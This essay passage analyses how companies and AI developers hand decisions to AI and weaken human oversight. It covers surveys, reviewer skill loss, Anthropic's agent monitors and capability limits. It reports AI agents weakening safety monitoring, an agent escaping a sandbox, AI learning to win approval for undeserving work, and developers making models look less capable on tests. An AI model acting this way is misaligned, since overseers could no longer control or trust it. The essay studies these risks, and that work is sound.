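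Asking people to read more is unrealistic. Even at Anthropic, non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Using all three kinds of tool, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

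The proposed explanation is that software is only as fast as its slowest stage, and people still do much of the reviewing and launching. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. The formula behind it can be written for a single stage as

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

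where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the work that AI delivers to that stage and *H* is the human effort there. The equal weights of one half are an assumption for this illustration. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%. Ten times as much AI work raises it by 26%, and no amount of AI can raise it further unless *H* grows too.

A company that has automated its coding therefore has a strong reason to speed up or drop human review next. This also follows from the earlier formula for dropping approval.

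However, Demirer told MIT Sloan that some human bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI isn't good at. Dropping approvals wouldn't speed up those tasks.

It is also unclear whether shipping faster wins customers. In a study of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Either way, a firm that gives up careful review to release more software might get little in return. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, and business buyers may respond differently.

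### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

Claude Code users can bring back the approval requests whenever they like, but this may not restore much oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that an operator whose machine nearly always works gets little practice, and so is poorly prepared when it fails. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may likewise forget how to find subtle errors in it, and a beginner may never learn how.

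Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI. Tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on their approvals may teach the AI to produce more output like that, which makes careful review even less likely. Without anyone intending it, an AI trained to satisfy its principal could learn to get approval for work that doesn't deserve it.

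This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from work other than programming, including an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That evidence supports the general worry about skill loss, but doesn't show how quickly programmers lose their skills or whether they can regain them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks people to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Another objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval can't guarantee it if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention.

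Their remedies partly support Anthropic's change. They want automated checks to handle what doesn't require judgement, so that people can focus on the decisions that do. But fewer requests also mean less practice, so they recommend that staff regularly do some of the work without AI and take turns reviewing.

They also suggest planting errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This is essentially what Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, and a company could do it with its staff every week. Reviewers who missed several errors could take a break or get more training. The company would then know whether its approval step was worth keeping, but the testing would take time and could become a way of spying on employees.

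These measures all slow a company down, at least at first, and managers who reward volume have little reason to adopt them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output had such a target. It counted completed pull requests whether or not anyone had read them.

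## How fast companies hand over decisions, and why some take them back

Developers at the software company that ordered a doubling of output needed about nine months with AI to reach it. Earlier technologies spread far more slowly. The economist Paul David made factory electrification the standard example in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), an article about why computers had not yet made firms much more productive. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, record the horsepower of equipment in US factories, and their figures give the share that came from electric motors:

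| Year | Share of factory horsepower from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

### Why electrification took decades

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), factories replaced this system with motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930.

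At first, many owners kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant instead of lining them up with a shaft. Buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer held up heavy shafts, and one department could change its layout without shutting down the others.

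To get the full benefit of electricity, an owner usually needed a new factory, even though the old one still worked. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) say the shift was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing a serviceable plant was unprofitable. The price of electricity also didn't fall substantially until after 1914 to 1917. Once owners built factories for electricity, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright attribute part of this growth to higher wages and a more stable workforce.

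In this account, factory owners delayed electrifying because waiting was profitable, and hardly any refused outright. A more obedient workforce would not have made them move faster. A firm that adds AI to an existing chain of approvals today is like an owner who used an electric motor to turn the old shaft, because most of the gain may come only when the firm reorganises. But unlike a motor, a coding agent can help with the reorganisation itself, by writing much of the software it requires.

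### Which delays can an obedient agent shorten?

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 204 leaders of US organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue what made AI agents hard to deploy. The most common answer, given by 58%, was getting data ready and accessible. An agent can do much of this *integration work*. At the freight broker, it could write and test the connection between the old pricing system and the new one, perhaps in weeks instead of a year. But the time saved comes from the agent's skill, and an equally skilled agent that voiced objections while doing the work would save nearly as much. Neither agent could settle which departments may see a customer's contract.

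*Retraining* people for a new process takes time. In the KPMG survey, 43% of leaders cited a shortage of human oversight skills, such as judging when to step in. A company can train people to supervise the agent, but removing the role is quicker, which is a reason to choose full delegation. An obedient agent will work under either arrangement.

Obedience matters most directly for *staff resistance*, because an AI that takes over a job has no job of its own to protect. Leaders told KPMG that 20% of employees resisted AI agents, up from 5% a quarter earlier, though they described almost all of this resistance as slight. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that more than half of leaders named each of the following as a reason: skills gaps, fear for jobs, extra work, and concerns about trust and ethics.

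Resistance also varied between industries, from 2% in technology to 36% in asset management and private equity. Obedient AI should therefore make more difference at an investment firm than at a software company, where there is little resistance to remove. But employees who keep their jobs and have to work with the agent can still object, and those who dislike it aren't necessarily defending an approval step.

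Companies sometimes skip bargaining with suppliers. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

Where a firm still has to negotiate, obedient AI could make the talks longer. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. A person with the right degree of stubbornness is hard to find, but a firm can choose an AI's aims quite freely. If both sides tell their agents to hold out, they may lose a deal that would have benefited both.

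An AI agent's obedience does little to reduce a company's liability. If a broker's AI offers a ruinous price and the customer accepts, the broker bears the loss even if the AI followed its instructions faithfully. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) describes companies that sort decisions by the consequences of an AI error. They let the AI act alone on low-risk work that they can easily undo, and keep people involved wherever an error could make the company liable.

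*Law* also stays in place, because obedient AI by definition works within it. Blake notes that EU rules require human accountability for decisions about consumer credit and hiring. Legal requirements may protect the human role better than managers' faith in their own judgement does. When KPMG asked leaders what makes companies override an AI's output, 47% named a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements, while only 29% named disagreement with their own business judgement.

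A company with a capable, obedient agent might therefore save a year of software work and several months of persuasion, but still wait just as long for its regulator.

### What the delay bought

Factories electrified slowly enough that most did so after safety rules existed. The first National Electrical Code, a set of US rules for safe wiring, appeared in 1897, when electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of factory power. In electronic trading, by contrast, fast firms had taken over market making before US regulators required automatic limits on orders.

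Delay has a downside, since workers and customers could have had some of the productivity gains of the 1920s earlier. It also does little good unless someone uses the time to learn. Companies that use AI have many failures to learn from. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the past year and then caused a failure that affected customers.

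A firm that learns from such a failure still has to be able to stop using the AI. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its cost exceeded approved limits. Obedient AI makes delegation quick to reverse only if the organisation can quickly decide to stop it. Since an obedient agent stops when its principal tells it to, much of the delay probably comes from finding out what is running and who may switch it off.

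### More agents and more restrictions

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, thinks companies should worry more about waiting too long to hand decisions to machines. In MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an August 2026 excerpt from his book, he argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep people in decisions a machine could already make.

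Cheek limits this claim to decisions that might not need a person, so it is hard to disagree with. If a machine decides just as well and much faster, waiting for a person wastes time. The dispute is over which decisions those are, and a firm may find out only by making expensive mistakes.

Some surveys support the view that companies are handing decisions to AI quickly. In Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), 81% of companies reported faster decisions and execution, although the value they got from AI was uneven. Kyndryl, an IT services company, surveyed 1,100 leaders, and two-thirds said they had given AI autonomous read and write access to their core systems, according to CIO Dive. EY (2026) found that companies were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were developing controls for them.

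Large companies account for most of the recent growth in the use of AI agents. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. If staff objections were the main obstacle, we might expect smaller firms to scale up first, because they have fewer people to persuade. Differences in money, skills and data seem more likely to explain the gap.

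Other evidence suggests caution. Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of companies in a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone. VentureBeat's surveys a year later asked about changes to *production* systems, the live software that a business and its customers depend on:

| VentureBeat survey, 2026 | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some production changes on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year* | 75% | 56% |
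| The same, among people who make the final decision on buying AI* | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human review* | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment | 31% | 30% |

*Only respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents.

KPMG found an even larger change among technology companies. Blake reports that the share of technology leaders whose companies had identified high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. By then, every company surveyed was deploying agents. The increase across all industries was much smaller. KPMG put the share at 49% in the third quarter of 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive gives 43% for another KPMG survey.

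Once a company has listed the decisions its agents may not make, managers can hand over the rest with less argument, so a ban on some decisions isn't necessarily a retreat from delegation. KPMG links stronger controls to more confident adoption, and in the quarter when 49% of companies reported such bans, the share deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

VentureBeat's August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that deploy agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, with a separate group each month.

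Reported use of OpenAI's tools nearly doubled in a month. Companies rarely adopt new software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways that also affected their other answers. Plumb points out that the decline also appeared among final decision-makers, which rules out one difference between the groups as the explanation but not the others.

The 56% also combines the 32% of organisations that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24% that were working towards it, so the total can fall when firms abandon a plan, even if none withdraws a permission it has already given. Respondents were no more likely in August than in July to expect human review to be their fastest-growing investment, so the new caution may not have changed their budgets.

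The jump from 22% to 67% in KPMG's surveys is too large to be random noise. Its industry surveys in the previous quarter covered 100 leaders each, and at that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 points. But KPMG's results often swing widely. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of leaders who named workforce resistance as a challenge fell from 47% to 21%, and the share who said they weren't yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 45% to 61%. Workplaces seldom change that much in three months, so some of these swings probably reflect who answered or how they understood the question.

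KPMG also describes the 62% inconsistently. In one place they are companies that deploy agents, and in another they are companies that are building, testing or deploying them, which includes some that haven't handed over any work.

The respondents are also mostly executives, who know their company's policy better than what employees do day to day. According to KPMG, 63% of organisations now require people to validate what agents produce, up from 22% in early 2025, but the coding studies found many people approving requests without reading them closely. Many of the organisations behind these surveys also have a commercial interest in AI. KPMG, Deloitte and EY advise companies on managing it, while Kyndryl and the sponsors of the survey in Fortune sell technology services.

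The surveys show that large companies are using more agents and also writing more rules about what agents may not do. We can't tell from the surveys how many approval steps have disappeared, or how many companies have brought one back.

### Is poorly controlled AI bad business?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect firms to keep control of AI because losing it is expensive. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but building useful products from them takes longer, and firms take longer still to change how they work.

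Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

They also argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They count monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs as control, along with human approval, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Self-driving cars fit this argument. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, while Waymo, a Cruise rival, kept expanding.

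The argument is strongest when a firm suffers from its own mistakes. When rent-setting software pushes rents too high, the landlord may lose a few tenants, but the tenants bear most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets won't fix such problems without regulation.

More basically, a company can control errors without human oversight. It might have AI that rarely makes mistakes, and other AI that checks it, but no employee who understands why the AI chose one supplier over another. Customers would have little reason to complain, and the company would do well in the market even though people had lost most of their say in its decisions. Claude Code's auto mode is a small step in this direction, because it replaces a weak human check with a stronger automated one.

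The business case for human approval also weakens as AI improves, because people have fewer mistakes to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms in risky fields will want years of evidence before they believe AI has improved. KPMG found that the share of organisations with significant employee adoption of AI rose from 10% to 44% in a year, but this doesn't refute that answer, because drafting an email with AI is very different from letting it choose a patient's treatment.

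### How hard do markets punish a badly run firm?

Cheek expects competition to hurt firms that delegate too slowly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hurt firms that delegate carelessly. Economists have found that competition often hurts badly managed firms only slightly.

In "Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries" (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured the quality of management at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked managers about 18 practices, such as how they set targets and dealt with poor performance. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But many badly managed firms were still in business, especially where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to the eldest son.

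Giovanni Dosi and colleagues studied manufacturing in the same four countries in "Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth" (2015). Industries became more productive mainly because individual firms improved, rather than because the best firms grew at the expense of the rest. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals explained little of its growth, which suggests that markets did not quickly reward the best firms.

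A firm whose approval steps reduce its productivity by a few percent could therefore survive for years. In the earlier model of how delegation spreads, this means that *s*, the growth advantage of delegating firms, is small. Few supervising firms would go bankrupt, which counts against the claim that competition will force every firm to delegate. But obedience also speeds up delegation the most when *s* is small.

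Weak competition is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a firm that drops a useful check may carry on for years before the damage shows. By then, its rivals may have dropped the check too.

Managers' beliefs can change much faster than market shares. In late 2025, KPMG found that 76% of leaders agreed that new companies built around AI were starting to take market share, up from 14% a quarter earlier. That jump is too fast to be evidence of lost customers, but a change in opinion is enough for selection by imitation, in which companies copy rivals they believe are succeeding. The best sales-related evidence so far, the study of app marketplaces, points to a weaker effect.

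Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to act as personal shoppers that can easily compare products and prices, which could intensify competition. Suppose a customer used to phone three freight brokers it knew, but now has an agent that asks 50 brokers for a quote and takes the best offer it gets within a minute. A broker whose pricing desk needs ten minutes would lose every such order. Hadfield and Koh also warn that agents might systematically favour certain marketplaces whatever their customers would prefer, which could make competition less fair.

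### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which humans lose influence gradually, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out organised resistance. In these scenarios, each loss makes the next more likely, and nothing provokes a reaction strong enough to slow the process. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would go through this without fighting over it.

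English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI with bad training data, and strikes over its use. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers. Jedlička also expects the results to differ between countries, because Europe protects workers more strongly and China's government controls companies more tightly.

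These examples are a good reason to doubt that human oversight will decline smoothly, but a turbulent decline could remove just as much of it. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also expects AI to create defenders, including workers and firms whose income depends on it.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but assume that security forces with AI would hold it off. That could be true once governments have soldiers and police that never refuse an order. It doesn't explain why people would accept all the earlier steps, taken while governments still depend on human forces.

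People may accept many of those steps because they don't notice them. A union can organise against 500 dismissals, but a company may stop reviewing its software changes without dismissing anyone, and the reviewers might even be relieved. If people do overlook such steps, we should expect resistance mainly where delegation eliminates jobs or causes a visible disaster, and much less where it only removes people's ability to say no.

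Obedient AI may replace an employee who would have refused an instruction, but voters, courts and customers outside the organisation can still object. Strikers are in a weaker position, because their power depends on the employer needing their work. In 2023, when studios couldn't yet replace them with AI, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use it. If AI could write scripts that audiences wanted to watch, studios could use it during a strike, and writers would need a law to protect them instead.

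## AI developers that hand research to their own models

AI developers can use their best models before anyone else. They also have an unusual reason to delegate work to these models, because a model that speeds up research helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that next model may speed up research even more.

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, though a person may still have decided what all that code should do. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The second figure is a closer measure of how far decisions have moved from people to Claude.

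### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which rates how far AI has automated a task from 0 to 5. At level 5, AI works entirely on its own. AI "leads" at level 4, where a person gives high-level instructions, AI does most of the work and the person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company arrived at its figure:

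1. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model graded how automated they were.

More than 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI "collaborates", and none reached level 5.

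A Claude model graded Claude's contribution, and a grader from the same family could share its blind spots. The 26% figure also doesn't show which decisions Claude made. Choosing which experiments to run matters more than running a hundred routine ones. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the danger as AI taking over more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

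METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly because it helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

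If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports a roughly consistent view from Anthropic in August, that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. At 1.8 times the pace, a developer finishes in five months what would take a rival without AI nine months, an advantage few companies in this race would give up.

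Anthropic asked for this delegation and gained from it, but Claude's obedience explains little of why the delegation grew. Claude already followed instructions in February, when it led almost none of the research. The main change by August was probably that Claude had become more capable. There is also no sign that Anthropic's researchers had been refusing or stalling this work before Claude took it on.

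An AI's obedience could matter more if its developer's staff wanted to stop something the company was doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other companies among those who had earlier called for action on AI. Such employees have influence partly because their companies can't do the research without them. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A company has less to fear from a walkout as AI becomes able to lead more of its research.

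### What is left of supervision

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. People can't approve each step at that scale, so software checks the agents first, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode.

One monitoring system examines actions before they happen. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A second system checks work the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. IT之家 reports that about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, go to human reviewers, which is one flagged transcript in 2,000.

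Human supervision goes beyond those 50 transcripts, because employees also direct their own agents and check the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that staff increasingly do "meta-work", such as building tools that show them what their agents are doing. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses it when they do. Anthropic could find out by planting dangerous actions among ordinary ones, as it did when it tested people's approvals of coding commands.

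People at Anthropic can still change or stop what the agents do, but understanding it is harder and may become harder still. The company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, who would normally learn the work well enough to supervise it in ten years.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The agents reduced oversight by following the instructions as they understood them, though no one had asked for that.

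### A promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening a restraint on itself, which is better evidence than an outsider's guess about its motives. This didn't require an obedient AI, since the company's leaders changed a policy they had written. Anthropic also hadn't lost its place to a less careful rival. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it in September as winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A promise to pause hardly constrains a company until the company has to keep it, so Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it might lose later.

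On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped commitments. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they can differ over what Anthropic should do even if they agree that its conduct doesn't match its warnings.

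Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the company's side in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He agrees with critics that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

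Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. A leading company has the most influence, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei calls this a real tension and accepts that Anthropic has surely made mistakes in dealing with it.

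The dispute is about whether a careful company near the front of the race slows it more than it speeds it up. Amodei is an interested party, which matters for his account of recruitment, but there is a recent public example of one developer copying another's openness. On 22 November, OpenAI published measurements of its models' progress, although this showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Anthropic published its own twelve days later.

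Publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for training. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company can restrain itself under competition, at least for a while and after a frightening incident. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, whether or not its rivals do the same, and some evaluators have started work.

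### Why a shared limit changes the payoffs

Suppose two AI developers face the same payoffs as the freight brokers. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 8 if both press on. If only one presses on, it gets 13 and the other gets 6.

If one developer promises to hold back whatever happens, its rival still does better by pressing on. Compared with both pressing on, the payoff is 2 lower for the developer that holds back and 5 higher for its rival. Anthropic makes roughly this argument against pausing on its own.

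The race to the top would change these numbers. Suppose a reputation for care is worth *b* to a developer, because it attracts better staff and more customers. Holding back is then the better choice against a careful rival if *b* is more than 3, and against a careless one if *b* is more than 2. Amodei in effect argues that *b* is large. It may well outweigh what a developer loses by publishing safety research or admitting evaluators, but Anthropic's decision in February suggests that the company didn't expect it to outweigh what it would lose by pausing.

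A shared limit with a penalty works like the fine in the brokers' game, which had to be more than 3. That assumed inspectors would catch every violation. If a developer that crosses the limit has only a chance *p* of getting caught and then pays a penalty *F*, holding back is the better choice when

*pF* > 3

A penalty of just over 6 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but it must be more than 30 if they catch one in ten. Better inspection can therefore replace harsher punishment, while a limit that nobody checks (*p* = 0) doesn't change anyone's incentives. The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of government contracts or access to chips.

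The calculation assumes that the prize for cheating stays at 13. If crossing the limit gave a developer a permanent lead, a penalty imposed a year later might not deter it. Inspectors would then have to stop the training before it finished.

### Measuring how capable a model is

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind.

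A limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one that developers already use during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The model reads a passage it has never seen and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average *loss* over *N* tokens is

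*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This would directly protect human oversight by delaying more capable models until people can keep track of what they do.

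Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless sees three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trying and receiving rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists OpenAI models that show how much this matters:

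| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores far higher. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models became much better.

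Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could shift the measured loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Firms under a rule tend to put effort into whatever the rule doesn't measure. Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

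Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful as one measure among several. One METR employee prefers it to measuring computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. The two companies agree that a common limit is worth having, and their disagreement over how to measure it looks manageable. Altman and Brockman's proposal has larger gaps, since it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

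### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would first have to test every developer's models in the same way. OpenAI currently measures loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, and Anthropic uses its own code too. Kaplan's comparison is therefore valid only for how fast each company's loss is falling. The score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens.

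A common set of test passages would help, but a developer subject to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of the incentive on an ordinary benchmark. It might present the passages in an unfamiliar format, for example. Outside evaluators would therefore have to choose the passages and run the test themselves.

Inspectors would also need to know about unreleased models, since a developer can use them to speed up its own research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access that its internal risk teams have. Inspectors could also check computing power, which Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A large secret training run would need chips and electricity that inspectors could measure. But as training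 becomes more efficient, a developer could cross the limit with less computing power.

Developers will resist showing their secrets to anyone who might pass them on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing. A limit could work the same way, with inspectors seeing everything and publishing only whether each developer had complied. The public and rival companies would then have to trust inspectors whose reasoning they couldn't check.

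A developer could stay below a capability limit and still let AI lead all of its research, so even perfect inspection of the limit wouldn't bring people back into the work. Of the proposals here, Amodei's comes closest to limiting delegation itself. He wants legislation to include testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops its own successors without people.

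Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the companies in it should regulate themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back could also use the agreement to protect their lead over newcomers. Both concerns are reasons for governments to set the limit, as regulators did when they required every stockbroker with direct access to an exchange to use automatic controls.

A national regulator can bind every broker on its own exchanges but not an AI developer in another country. If American companies hold back and a Chinese company doesn't, the Chinese company still gets the payoff of 13. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Coordinating with China would be harder than reaching an agreement between companies because, as OpenAI acknowledges, countries increasingly see having the most capable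 AI as vital to their security.

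## Drones and targeting software in Ukraine and Iran

If competition forces anyone to give up human oversight, it would probably be armies at war, because an army that falls behind loses soldiers and territory, whereas a freight broker loses customers.

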